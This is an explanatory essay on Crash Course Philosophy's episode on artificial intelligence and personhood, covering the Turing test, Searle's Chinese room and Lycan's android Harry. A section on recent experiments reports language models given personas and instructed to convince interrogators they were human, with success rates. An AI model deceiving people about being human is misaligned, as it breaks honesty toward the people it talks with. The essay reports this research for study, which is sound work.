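# Artificial Intelligence &amp; Personhood: Crash Course Philosophy #23

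## The episode, its makers and its running order

*Artificial Intelligence & Personhood* is a YouTube video of about ten minutes in which Hank Green, the presenter, asks whether a machine could think and whether it could be a person. Crash Course, the educational channel that Green founded with his brother John, published it on 8 August 2016 as number 23 of the 46 episodes of *Crash Course Philosophy*. Ruth Tallman, a philosopher, wrote the series. Green explains the ideas of three thinkers: Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed a test for machine thought in 1950; William Lycan, an American philosopher who imagined an android called Harry; and John Searle, another American philosopher, whose "Chinese room" thought experiment is a standard argument against the idea that computers can think. In a running joke, Green suspects that his brother is a robot.

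### Crash Course and the people behind the episode

Crash Course began in January 2012, when the Greens started posting courses in world history and biology with start-up money from YouTube. John was already a bestselling novelist, and the brothers had been making videos together since 2007. *Behind the Scenes With Crash Course's Popular Religions Series* (2025), a profile from The Pew Charitable Trusts, notes that they also founded Complexly, the company that produces the channel. In a typical episode, one presenter talks fast to the camera for about ten minutes, with jokes, pop-culture references and animated drawings. A few dozen episodes make up a course. Mike Rugnetta, who hosted the series on mythology and theatre, describes the goal as fitting an entire AP course, or its equivalent, into a set of videos that teachers and students can use as an aid. (AP, or Advanced Placement, courses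 are college-level courses taken in American high schools.) The philosophy playlist's description, copied in Video Highlight's *Philosophy*, similarly offers an "introductory Western philosophy college level curriculum", after which viewers should be able to build arguments, spot fallacies and apply philosophical ideas to ethical questions. When the series started, Jones (2016), in *Crash Course Philosophy*, a notice for the website Open Culture, compared its pace to "the speed of advertising" and insisted that this was no insult. Jones thought the videos might work well for people comfortable at that speed, while anyone who needed more time to think could use them as an introduction.

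Before the philosophy series, Hank Green had presented biology, chemistry, psychology and anatomy on the channel. In the series trailer, transcribed in Coconote's *Crash Course Philosophy Introduction*, he says that after years of teaching sciences, he wants to explore the older discipline from which much of their method comes. "What is consciousness?" is the first of the big questions he lists there.

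The presenter was a science communicator, while Tallman was trained in philosophy. She took her doctorate at the University of Oklahoma, where she wrote *A Convergence Account of Ethics and Aesthetics* (2010), in which she argued that moral and aesthetic value have the same standing in reality, and that people reach both kinds of judgment through a mixture of convention, emotion, reason and a preference for what is useful. According to the publisher's biography for *Saturday Night Live and Philosophy* (2020), she was by then chairing the philosophy department at Hillsborough Community College in Tampa, Florida, leading summer seminars in bioethics at Yale and researching relations between doctors and patients. She co-edited that book and wrote its opening chapter, on why comedians may "punch up" but not down. A publication list at Clarkson University names her as co-author of a 2021 article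 in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* on racial equity in allocating scarce resources during the COVID-19 pandemic.

None of that work is in the philosophy of mind or of computing. Tallman is an ethicist who likes popular culture, and the script clearly reflects an ethicist's interest in artificial intelligence, which it presents as important because people may one day have to decide how to treat it. Bioethicists often argue about who counts as a person because much of the debate over abortion and the end of life depends on the answer.

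Tallman also had to work quickly, as her 46 scripts went out over the 53 weeks the series ran, from 8 February 2016 to 13 February 2017. Chris Harrison, who co-wrote the channel's computer science course the following year, called a comparable job "a massive endeavor". It involved writing forty scripts at roughly one a week, just under 100,000 words in all.

PBS Digital Studios, the web-video arm of the American public broadcaster, had been a partner of Crash Course since 2015 and helped fund the channel and find it sponsors. Squarespace, which sells tools for building websites, sponsored this episode and has an advertisement at each end of the video. Green recorded the philosophy series in Missoula, Montana, in a building that also houses his science channel SciShow. Thought Café, a design studio, supplied the graphics. Nicole Sweeney, a Crash Course producer, has said that a ten-minute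 episode takes about an hour to film. An editor then makes a first cut, and the animators work from that.

In the spoken credits at the end of the transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube, Green names PBS, the studio and Thought Café, and thanks everyone else as "all of these awesome people". Judging by the copy in Kidibot's *Artificial Intelligence & Personhood*, the video's YouTube description doesn't name a writer, script editor or consultant either. If the series had a philosophy consultant besides Tallman, neither source names them. Blake de Pastino edited the scripts for the courses that Crash Course filmed in Missoula, so he very probably edited this one. Sweeney has also said that she and the host of a series go over each script after the edit, so the joke about John could have come from Tallman or Green.

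### Where the episode falls in the series, and what it takes for granted

Number 23 of 46 is the halfway point of the course and comes near the end of a run of episodes about what a person is. The run starts in June 2016 with an episode on Batman and identity. In number 19, *Personal Identity*, Green asks whether the body or the memories make someone the same person over time. Number 21, *Personhood*, went out on 25 July. An episode on the mind-body problem, the question of how thoughts and feelings relate to the physical body, followed a week later. The summary in TMDB's *Philosophy* places it in "our unit on identity". The episode on artificial intelligence went out on 8 August and the one on free will, number 24, on 15 August. Green ends number 23 by saying that free will has been "lurking around this discussion". The subject is implicit in his argument a few minutes earlier that genes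 and parents program human beings much as engineers would program a robot, and that both humans and robots can go beyond their programming.

*Personhood* is the most important of these neighbouring episodes. It draws a distinction that Green does not repeat in number 23, although half of that episode makes little sense without it. He only reminds viewers that the subject came up "a couple of weeks ago".

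Green had said, in the transcript that LingQ carries as *Personhood*, that "human" is a biological term for anything with human DNA, while "person" is a moral term. Persons are members of "our moral community", the beings whose interests others have to take into account for their own sake. In everyday English the two words cover nearly the same individuals, so Green uses Superman to show the difference. Superman comes from the planet Krypton and has no human DNA, so he isn't human. Yet hardly anyone who met him would doubt that he was a person, and part of what makes his enemy Lex Luthor hateful is that Luthor holds his origins against him. Green's other candidates for non-human persons include the gorilla Koko and two artificial minds from films, the robot WALL-E and Samantha, the operating system in *Her*.

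If being human does not make someone a person, there could also be humans who are not persons. Green mentions fetuses and patients in a persistent vegetative state as cases on which careful thinkers disagree. He then goes through several rival tests for personhood without choosing among them. His topic throughout is moral standing, not legal personhood, which is the status of holding rights or duties in law. Companies have legal personhood even though they are not thought to have minds.

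"Could a robot be a person?" is a sensible question only if "person" and "human" mean different things. A robot is plainly not a human, so if the two words meant the same thing, the answer would be no. Someone who finds episode 23 through a search, without having seen episode 21, has to work out the distinction from the examples.

### The running order

The episode runs as follows.

1. Green confides that he is worried about his brother. John looks human and acts human, most of the time, but Green has never had a look at his inner workings. The title music plays.
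2. Green recalls the episode on personhood and asks whether a non-living being could be a person too. He presents this as a practical matter, since people will need to know how to treat such beings if they ever build them.
3. He separates weak AI, a system that mimics some aspect of human intelligence over a narrow range, from strong AI, a machine that actually thinks as humans do. Siri, spell-checkers and even old calculators are weak AI, and nobody, he says, has yet designed the strong kind.
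4. The Turing test comes next: a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and must tell which is which. Green adds that people judge one another by behaviour in much the same way.
5. He introduces Harry, Lycan's android, who plays golf and the viola, gets nervous and has a weakness for expensive gin. Someone might deny that Harry is a person because engineers programmed him, or because he has no soul, no children or no blood, and Green answers each objection on Harry's behalf.
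6. Green returns briefly to Turing, who expected a machine to pass the test by the year 2000, and reports that the job has turned out to be very hard.
7. An animated segment, the Thought Bubble, tells the story of the Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a code book. Searle's conclusion is that a machine could pass for human and still understand nothing.
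8. Green gives the best-known objection to Searle, which philosophers call the systems reply, though he does not use the name: the whole room understands Chinese, even if the person inside it does not.
9. He comes back to John, still unsure, and decides that John would be his brother even with motor oil inside.
10. A recap, a trailer for the episode on free will, the sponsor's message and the credits fill the rest.

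Harry gets the longest stretch of the script, but the summary on the channel's website, Crash Course's *Artificial Intelligence & Personhood*, leaves out both Harry and Lycan. It mentions only the Turing test, the Chinese room and the question of whether John is a robot. In the episode, Green makes the case that an android could be a person before he introduces Searle's doubt that any computer could understand a word.

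### The robot brother and the problem of other minds

The joke about John is a version of an old philosophical puzzle, the problem of other minds. Each of us knows our own thoughts and feelings directly, but we can only infer that other people have minds from their words, faces and movements. The puzzle is what justifies that inference. Green never names it, but he sets it up in his first few sentences. John looks and behaves like a human, and Green asks how he could "really-100-percent-for-sure know" that John is what he seems. Green also answers the objection that he would have noticed if his parents had brought home a machine. He is the younger brother, so for all he knows, John came from Radio Shack, the electronics chain, before Green was born.

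A brother is a good choice for this example. People can easily doubt that a stranger has a mind, but doubting it of someone they grew up with is absurd. That absurdity makes it plain that knowing somebody for longer only gives us more of the same sort of behaviour to observe. The joke also involved someone familiar to regular viewers, who knew John from his own courses on the channel.

Green returns to the joke during the segment on the Turing test, this time applying it to himself. He says that he could be a robot, and so could the crew, but he doesn't believe this about his colleagues because they act as he has come to expect people to act. Viewers who find the Turing test a strange way to look for a mind thus hear that everyone already relies on something like it. Green then introduces Harry, who "like John Green, gives every impression of being a person", and who one day cuts himself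 and leaks motor oil.

Green returns to the oil joke in the last lines and makes it his conclusion. He says Harry has made him realize that "we don't actually know what's going on inside any of us". He does not claim to have found out what John is, but says John would "still be my brother" even if he turned out to have motor oil instead of blood.

The joke about John raises two questions, and the ending depends on the difference between them. Whether John is a robot is a question about what he is made of, and opening him up would settle it. It would not settle the philosophical question of whether he has a mind, just as seeing a brain does not settle that question for anyone else. Green talks at first as though looking inside John would tell him everything he wanted to know, but at the end he imagines looking, finding oil, and regarding John no differently. By then, being a "brother" depends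 on a shared life rather than on birth. Green made a similar change to "person" two weeks earlier, when he separated it from biology.

Crash Course later included a robot John, called John Green Bot, in its 2019 course on artificial intelligence. According to the episode list in Cascade PBS's *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence*, he writes a novel and learns to tell donuts from bagels. There is no record of whether the philosophy episode inspired the character.

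## The Turing test, the Chinese room and what "strong AI" means

Green says in the episode that nobody has yet designed strong AI. Few people would have disagreed in 2016, but the claim is hard to assess because Green uses the term differently from Searle, who introduced it.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Green uses "weak AI" for systems with a narrow range of abilities and "strong AI" for systems that think as humans do. In the VoiceTube transcript, he also describes strong AI as an inorganic system that does whatever our brains do, and says that weak AI "keeps getting stronger".

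That last remark puts weak and strong AI on a single scale, as though a spell-checker that kept improving would eventually think, although how much a machine can do is a separate question from whether it has a mind. A machine might talk sensibly about any subject while understanding nothing. Neither of Green's terms fits such a machine, which is a problem because it is the one Searle asks people to imagine.

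In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" and "strong AI" to name two claims about computers rather than two kinds of computer. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets psychologists state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program also explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI.

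Searle's main example shows how differently he and the episode use the terms. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories set in restaurants. If a man in a story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could work out, without being told, that he hadn't eaten it. It could do very little else, so in the episode's sense it was weak AI. Yet anyone who believed that it literally understood the story was committed to strong AI in Searle's sense.

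### Turing's game and Green's version of it

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He proposed to discuss that question instead of "Can machines think?"

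Green leaves out the man and the woman and describes a text conversation with one human and one computer. Most people now understand the test this way, and Turing's own wording moves closer to it later in the paper, where a man takes the woman's part. Green is also right that the interrogator may ask anything and that the players may lie. Turing expected the machine to get sums wrong on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

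Green leaves out Turing's comparison. He says, "If a machine can fool a human into thinking it's a human ..." On that wording, fooling one gullible judge would be enough. Turing asked how often interrogators would be wrong over many games, and compared that with how often a human impostor fooled them.

Turing was not testing for strong AI, either. He wrote thirty years before Searle introduced the term, and some years before anyone spoke of "artificial intelligence". He could have tested for the same idea before it had a name, but strong AI includes a claim about which programs are sufficient for a mind, and Turing had deliberately chosen a different question.

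Green says that in Turing's view, "all it means for something to think like us" is that it can convince us that it does. But Turing declined to define "think", and called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike human thought that it would lose the imitation game. Thinking therefore cannot be the same as being able to win, though Turing did consider winning good enough grounds for saying that a machine thinks. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland quotes the logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, who thought the paper was meant less as a deep contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda". Turing wanted people to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

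Green's stronger point is that we also judge one another by behaviour. Turing made much the same point in reply to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had insisted that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, one could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. Instead, he wrote, we usually adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He acknowledged a mystery about consciousness, but doubted that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

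Green says that in 1950 there were "really no computers, to speak of". That fits ordinary life, since very few people had seen one. But Turing wrote that several digital computers were already "in working order", and he discussed in some detail the machine at Manchester, which could store about 165,000 binary digits. He also considered why nobody should try the experiment straight away, and answered that he was asking about imaginable computers rather than the ones then available.

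### What Turing forecast for the year 2000

Green reports that Turing thought a machine would pass by 2000. Green has the date about right, but Turing's forecast was more modest. He believed that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

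In each game the interrogator chooses which of two players is the machine. With the machine Turing imagined for 2000, the interrogator would be right at most 70 per cent of the time, so the machine would pass for the human at least 30 per cent of the time. If a machine were indistinguishable from a person, the interrogator would be right only half the time, the same as by tossing a coin.

Whether that counts as a pass depends on how often the man fools the interrogator in the original game, and Turing gave no figure. The machine would have equalled men who succeeded in 30 per cent of games, but fallen well short of men who succeeded in half. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also treats the five minutes and the 70 per cent as a prediction that Turing kept separate from his criterion.

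Turing made a second forecast that Green doesn't mention. He thought that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast was about how people would talk, so it could fail even if a machine did well at the game. People still disagreed about whether machines could think sixteen years after Turing's date, when Green built an episode around the question.

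### What has happened since the episode

In 2016 Green could fairly say that it had been "really hard to design a program that can pass the Turing Test", but this is no longer the case. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two experiments with large language models, systems that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a third experiment with longer conversations.

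For the first two, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. An interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Participants played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. If interrogators had failed to spot even ELIZA, that would have suggested they were guessing.

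Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two sets of instructions. The shorter set gave some background information and told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The longer set also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

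| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not used |
| GPT-5, persona | not used | not used | not used | 59% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not used |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not used |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not used |

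With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real humans in both groups by more than chance would explain, and LLaMa did about as well as they did. In the longer experiment, 205 people played 396 fifteen-minute games, and interrogators still did no better than chance at picking out GPT-5 or LLaMa.

The table also shows how low Turing's 30 per cent was. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa exceeded it overall without a persona, although the students could tell them from people. ELIZA, which was half a century old when the episode was released, came within three points of it among the Prolific volunteers. Turing was much too optimistic about how little storage would be needed. His billion binary digits were about 6,000 times what the Manchester machine could hold, but LLaMa's 405 billion adjustable numbers, at the usual sixteen binary digits each, take up about 6,500 times his figure.

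Green explained the long wait by saying that "we can think outside of our programming in ways that computer programs can't". This is hard to reconcile with his claim, a few minutes earlier, that the android Harry can also go beyond his programming. It also resembles an objection that Turing answered in 1950. Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because nobody foresees everything that follows from a set of instructions.

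The experiments don't support Green's explanation much, because GPT-4.5 became convincing when it got more detailed instructions, which hardly counts as escaping its programming. His point may still partly hold, since a person had to write those instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so.

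Later work has weakened even that. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish and had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions, which were to play a young Finn who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists. They expected the judges to identify the model, since models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish is quite different from the written language. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. With so few judges, the study could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine, and the model also had the advantage of access to the length of the human's answers. Still, the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only two.

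By contrast, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites ten earlier tests in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times, and calls for longer conversations that include voice and video. The fifteen-minute and Finnish experiments address the concern about length, at least for ordinary judges using text. Wellyanto and colleagues propose a harder game, in which the machine has to pass for a particular person among people who know them. When friends and colleagues had to choose between one of the researchers and a system that drew on ten years of that researcher's messages, they chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to tell whether they did better than guessing.

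Jones and Bergen doubt that the test mainly measures intelligence. Interrogators tried small talk in 61 per cent of games, and only 12 per cent of games included the kind of questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had in mind. When interrogators took ignorance as a sign that they were talking to a human, they were usually right, which makes Turing's example of slow and faulty addition look shrewd.

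Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, prefers not to speak of "the" Turing test, because so much depends on the judges, the time allowed and the pass mark. He writes that the best models pass an easy version with ordinary judges, five minutes and a 30 per cent error rate. The results above already go somewhat beyond that. He doubts that any machine will soon pass a version in which experts have unlimited time and detection tools and need only do slightly better than chance to catch it. That would be an absurd standard for consciousness, because intelligent aliens would fail it too. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to think that a test of intermediate difficulty would reliably reveal consciousness, and he thinks Turing was wise to leave the subject alone.

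### The Chinese room, step by step

Green asks what will happen when a machine passes the Turing test, then presents Searle's view that passing would prove little. The Thought Bubble tells the story of the Chinese room well but simplifies it. In the original, Searle imagined himself as the person inside and modelled the task on Schank's program. He receives background information, then a story, then questions, all in Chinese, which looks to him like "meaningless squiggles". He follows rules written in English to choose which symbols to hand back.

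In a part of the thought experiment that the episode omits, the people outside also pass in stories in English, and Searle answers questions about them in the ordinary way. His English and Chinese answers seem equally good to anyone reading them, but he knows that he understands only the English ones.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A program consists of formal rules, which identify symbols by their shape and take no account of what they mean.
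2. A person could, in principle, follow the rules of any program by hand.
3. With the right rules, someone who knows no Chinese could therefore give answers as good as a native speaker's.
4. That person would still not understand Chinese.
5. Nothing else in the room would understand it either.
6. So running the right program is not enough for understanding, and strong AI in Searle's sense is false.

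Green concludes from this that passing for human doesn't prove that a machine has a mind. Searle believed that too, but his argument goes further. Many people who think computers could have minds would agree that good answers aren't enough, and that the machine must also produce them by the right internal process. Searle replies that if this process is any kind of program, he can carry it out himself in the room and still understand nothing.

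The episode makes one clear mistake about Searle, at the end of the segment, when Green says that Searle thinks real understanding "is impossible for a computer to ever achieve". In the paper, Searle asks whether a machine could think and answers "obviously, yes", because human beings are machines of that kind. He thinks a machine built by people could also think if it duplicated whatever in the brain causes thought, perhaps using quite different chemistry. He even allows that a digital computer could think, if the term is used loosely enough to include brains. He denies only that something could think *solely* because it was running the right program. In his view, a simulation of the brain's activity would not be enough unless it also had the brain's power to cause mental states.

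Green and Searle mean different things by "strong AI". Green defined it as an inorganic system that does whatever our brains do. Searle rejected strong AI in his own sense of the term, but he left open whether a system like the one Green describes could exist. The episode therefore presents him as ruling out a machine that he was prepared to allow.

### The systems reply and what came after it

Green ends the discussion with the systems reply, which denies step 5 by claiming that the room as a whole understands. He compares the room to a brain, in which no single region knows English. Green then goes back to discussing his brother, so viewers could easily assume that Searle had no answer.

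Searle answered this objection in the same paper. He imagined the man memorising the rule book and all the symbols, then leaving the room and working outdoors, doing every step in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, Searle argued, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so the system doesn't either.

In a rejoinder that Searle also discusses, defenders of the systems reply argue that the man may now contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese, with very little contact between them. When asked in English what the story was about, the man has no idea, but when asked in Chinese, he talks about the hamburger. Searle relies on the English answer, and his critics ask why the Chinese one should count for less. The fact that the Chinese system is part of the man doesn't settle the question, because a part can have properties that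 the whole lacks.

Searle thought the two systems were nothing alike. The English one knows that the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He argued that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives the right answers by running a program, and whether that is enough is the question in dispute. If it were enough, he added, we might have to credit the stomach with understanding, since we can describe digestion as information processing too.

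He is right that the systems reply does not prove that anything understands Chinese, but it only has to show that Searle has not ruled this out. Searle's claim that the Chinese system knows nothing but squiggles is what his critics dispute. Schwitzgebel sees the same weakness, that the argument depends on an intuition that neither the man nor any larger system knows Chinese.

Schwitzgebel gives a reason to distrust that intuition. People tend to picture a man leafing through a thick book, and it seems plausible that nobody in that scene knows Chinese. But a modern language model carries out hundreds of trillions of instructions, which would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes. If the book instead listed a reply to every possible five minutes of input, with one of 3,000 characters arriving each second, it would need a page for each of 3,000³⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is far more than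 the number of atoms in the observable universe. Searle could reply that the case only needs to be possible in principle. But Schwitzgebel argues that our sense of what is obvious comes from ordinary books and ordinary people, and may be worthless at this scale.

None of this shows that anything in the room would understand Chinese. Schwitzgebel thinks it may well be that nothing would, and he shares Searle's suspicion of systems built to imitate human conversation. He also discusses a similar, more recent thought experiment from Emily Bender and colleagues, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. Bender and colleagues expected the octopus to fail when the other islander needed help with something new, such as building a catapult for coconuts. Language models have since handled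 unfamiliar tasks better than such critics expected in 2020. Schwitzgebel considers it an open question whether the mistakes they still make come from a basic lack of understanding or from specific gaps in their abilities.

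## Harry the android and whether a machine could be a person

Before Green discusses the Chinese room, he declares Harry a person, using an argument he credits to Lycan. Much of that argument appears in Lycan's own writing. But in his later essay about Harry, Lycan asks whether an android could feel anything and does not address what people would owe to one that did.

### Where Harry comes from

Lycan lectured on "The Civil Rights of Robots" at Kansas State University in 1972, and Harry appeared in print in 1985, in Lycan's chapter *Abortion and the Civil Rights of Machines*. Both subjects in that title depend on what gives a being moral standing, which made the chapter a natural source for an ethicist like Tallman. Its bibliography includes a 1973 paper on abortion by the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, whose test of personhood Green had explained two weeks before he introduced Harry.

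Lycan brought Harry back in his 1987 book *Consciousness* and again in *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), an abridged book chapter that the National Humanities Center put online with comments from philosophers and scientists. In the essay, Harry looks entirely human and can do whatever a "rather talented late 20th-century American adult" can do. The golf, the viola and the gin are not in the essay, and neither are the episode's points about souls and programming. These details probably come from the earlier texts, though Tallman may have added some herself.

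Green leaves out a detail from Lycan's essay. Lycan supposes that information flows through Harry in much the same pattern as through a human being, although the hardware is different. Lycan's Harry therefore resembles people in how he works as well as in how he acts.

Lycan asks whether Harry has "qualitative experience", the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to be in pain. He notes that some philosophers would readily grant that Harry has beliefs but would be reluctant to grant that he has qualitative experience.

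### The argument

In the episode, the case for Harry goes like this.

1. Harry behaves in every way as a person does.
2. Behaviour is our evidence that other human beings have minds.
3. So we have the same evidence that Harry has a mind.
4. Harry differs from us in other ways: engineers built and programmed him, he may have no soul, he can't have children, and he has motor oil where we have blood.
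5. None of these differences matters.
6. So Harry is a person.

Lycan spends most of his effort on the second and third steps. He accepts that evidence from behaviour can be misleading, but he argues that anyone who thinks Harry feels nothing has to produce a "defeater", some further fact that cancels the evidence. He doesn't think ignorance of Harry's insides counts as one. Children know nothing about neurons, yet they have good reason to believe that other people have feelings. He also thinks that if we watched a video of aliens who behaved just like humans, we would credit them with minds without hesitation.

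Lycan adds the story of Henrietta, a woman with a virus that is destroying her nervous system. Surgeons replace her neurons a few at a time with electronic devices that do the same work, until her nervous system contains no living tissue. Her personality survives, and she still describes her sensations as vividly as before. Anyone who believes that machines cannot feel must say that Henrietta stopped feeling at some point during the process, and Lycan doubts that they could say when. Anyone who thinks she also died must accept that she can still answer questions.

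The fifth step of the argument is harder to assess because a difference can matter in itself or as evidence of something else that matters. Few people think neurons are valuable for their own sake, but Harry's lack of them could be a reason to suspect that he is never in pain.

### How good are Green's answers?

In the VoiceTube transcript, Green responds to the objection that engineers programmed Harry by asking, "weren't we all?" He means that our genes and parents programmed us, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks persons must be free of outside influence.

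It does less well against the philosopher Paul Ziff's version of the objection, which Long (2010) takes up in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*. An engineer could build a robot that acted exhausted after lifting a feather, or cried out when someone gently caressed it. Nobody would take this as evidence of tiredness or pain. Long argues that more suitable reactions would be no better as evidence, because the engineer would still have chosen them. Human upbringing is different, because toddlers can already feel pain when their parents teach them to say "ouch".

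Lycan answers worries about Harry's origin with a third character, Hubert, whom scientists assemble from synthetic human cells as an exact molecular copy of a living person. Hubert would surely feel things, or at least his artificial origin would be a poor reason to deny it. Being manufactured therefore does not rule out feeling. This doesn't fully answer Long, though, because Hubert's makers copied whatever causes pain in a human body, and Harry's makers may have copied only the behaviour.

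Green's two remarks about going beyond one's programming don't conflict if the first is about an imaginary android and the second is about the software of 2016. But then Harry can go beyond his programming only because he was imagined that way, which is no reason to expect a real machine to do it.

Green argues that a God who can put a soul into a fertilised egg could put one into Harry. Turing made a similar argument in 1950, and Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, agree that a god who cares about human consciousness might well give a soul to the right sort of machine. This argument shows only that Harry could have a soul. Someone who thinks that persons need souls will still want to know whether he has one, but they can't check whether John has one either.

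Green's answer about children is the most straightforward, since plenty of humans cannot have them and we still call those humans persons. In the essay, reproduction is part of a broader objection that Harry isn't alive. Lycan points out that a machine might move, regulate itself and make copies of itself. It probably wouldn't metabolise food or be made of protein, but he can't see why either should decide whether something has experiences. Long disagrees. Living things have needs of their own, such as food and safety, and he thinks behaviour expresses feelings only because it grows out of such needs. Lycan replied that he and Long had reached a stalemate.

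The remaining difference is that Harry has motor oil instead of blood. Green asks whether blood is really "the thing that makes you you", but hardly anyone thinks it is, and the brain would have been a harder case for him. In a comment on Lycan's essay, the philosopher William Robinson pointed out that researchers look for the causes of experience in the activity of particular groups of neurons. Harry may have experiences if his electronics can enter the same states, but we have no reason to think so if they produce the same behaviour in some other way. Another commenter, Cara Spencer, argued that we attribute feelings to people not just because of how they behave but also because we can see, as even a child can, that they are like us.

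Lycan conceded that knowing something is made of similar material would strengthen the case that it feels, and that Henrietta's story does not settle the matter. So having electronics instead of neurons is at least relevant evidence about whether a machine feels, though having oil instead of blood may be morally trivial.

This also limits Green's comparison with race and sex. He says that people have at times been labelled non-persons for their skin colour or sex organs, and that such thinking doesn't survive scrutiny. Lycan makes a narrower comparison in a note, writing that discriminating against Harry for his birthplace or origin would be "almost literally a case of racism". Schwitzgebel and Garza generalise the idea as the Difference Test. Anyone who gives one kind of being less moral consideration than another should be able to name a relevant difference, and skin colour and gender don't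 qualify.

The comparison with skin colour works if Harry has a mental life like ours, because what he is made of would then be just as irrelevant, but it can't show that he has one. A completely different kind of brain gives some reason to doubt that someone feels pain, while skin colour gives none. Someone who hesitates to call Harry a person for that reason may be wrong, but isn't necessarily a bigot.

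### Does Harry feel anything?

Green tells viewers at the start that Harry "has intentions and emotions". If he does, little is left to argue about, since most people who deny that robots could be persons do so because they think robots have no emotions. Lycan avoids this mistake by describing Harry's behaviour and inner organisation first, then asking whether feelings come with them.

Another commenter, Pentti Haikonen, complained that Harry has no more feelings than Homer Simpson, because neither of them exists. Lycan replied that his opponents had claimed that no robot could possibly feel, however closely it resembled a human being. He needs only a coherent imaginary case to refute that claim. He accepted that there might be practical reasons why nobody could build a feeling machine out of electronic parts, and said that scientists would have to discover them. His conclusion is therefore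 much more modest than "Harry's a person" sounds, because it leaves open whether any actual machine feels.

A more recent objection concerns machines that people build to seem human. In nature, a mimic has a visible feature because of how others respond to that feature in a different species. Predators avoid monarch butterflies, which are toxic, and viceroy butterflies benefit from having similar wings. Anyone who knows this can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic. It might be, but showing that would take separate evidence.

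Schwitzgebel argues that the same holds for some AI systems. Engineers trained early language models such as GPT-3 to produce text resembling human text. Readers normally take such text as a sign of a conscious author, but it loses its usual value as evidence when a model has been trained to produce that resemblance. His deliberately weak conclusion is that this removes one reason to believe such a system is conscious, without giving any reason to believe it isn't.

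This objection applies less neatly to newer chatbots. After learning from human text, they go through further training that rewards answers that people approve of or that are correct by some outside standard. Schwitzgebel still thinks the suspicion is justified, because the chatbots' humanlike manner comes mainly from the text. He would drop the objection for a machine that learned mostly by succeeding at complex tasks in the world.

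Harry looks very much like a mimic. Lycan calls him a "flawless human simulator" whose appearance is a brilliant makeup job. If we discovered that engineers had designed Harry to pass for human, his winces would be weaker evidence of consciousness than John's, since nobody designed John to seem conscious. The Harry of the essay can be partly defended against this objection because he also resembles humans in how he processes information. The objection is stronger against Green's Harry because we have only his behaviour to judge by.

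### From having a mind to being a person

Even if Harry does think, the episode gives no reason for its further claim that he is a person, although Green had defined "person" as a moral term two weeks earlier. Green says that finding oil inside Harry shouldn't lower his "cognitive state" from person to person-like, as if being a person depended only on how someone's mind works.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. There could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any relevant way, they say, and those beings would deserve similar consideration. They think that only psychological and social facts are directly relevant, so a being's materials matter only through their effects on these.

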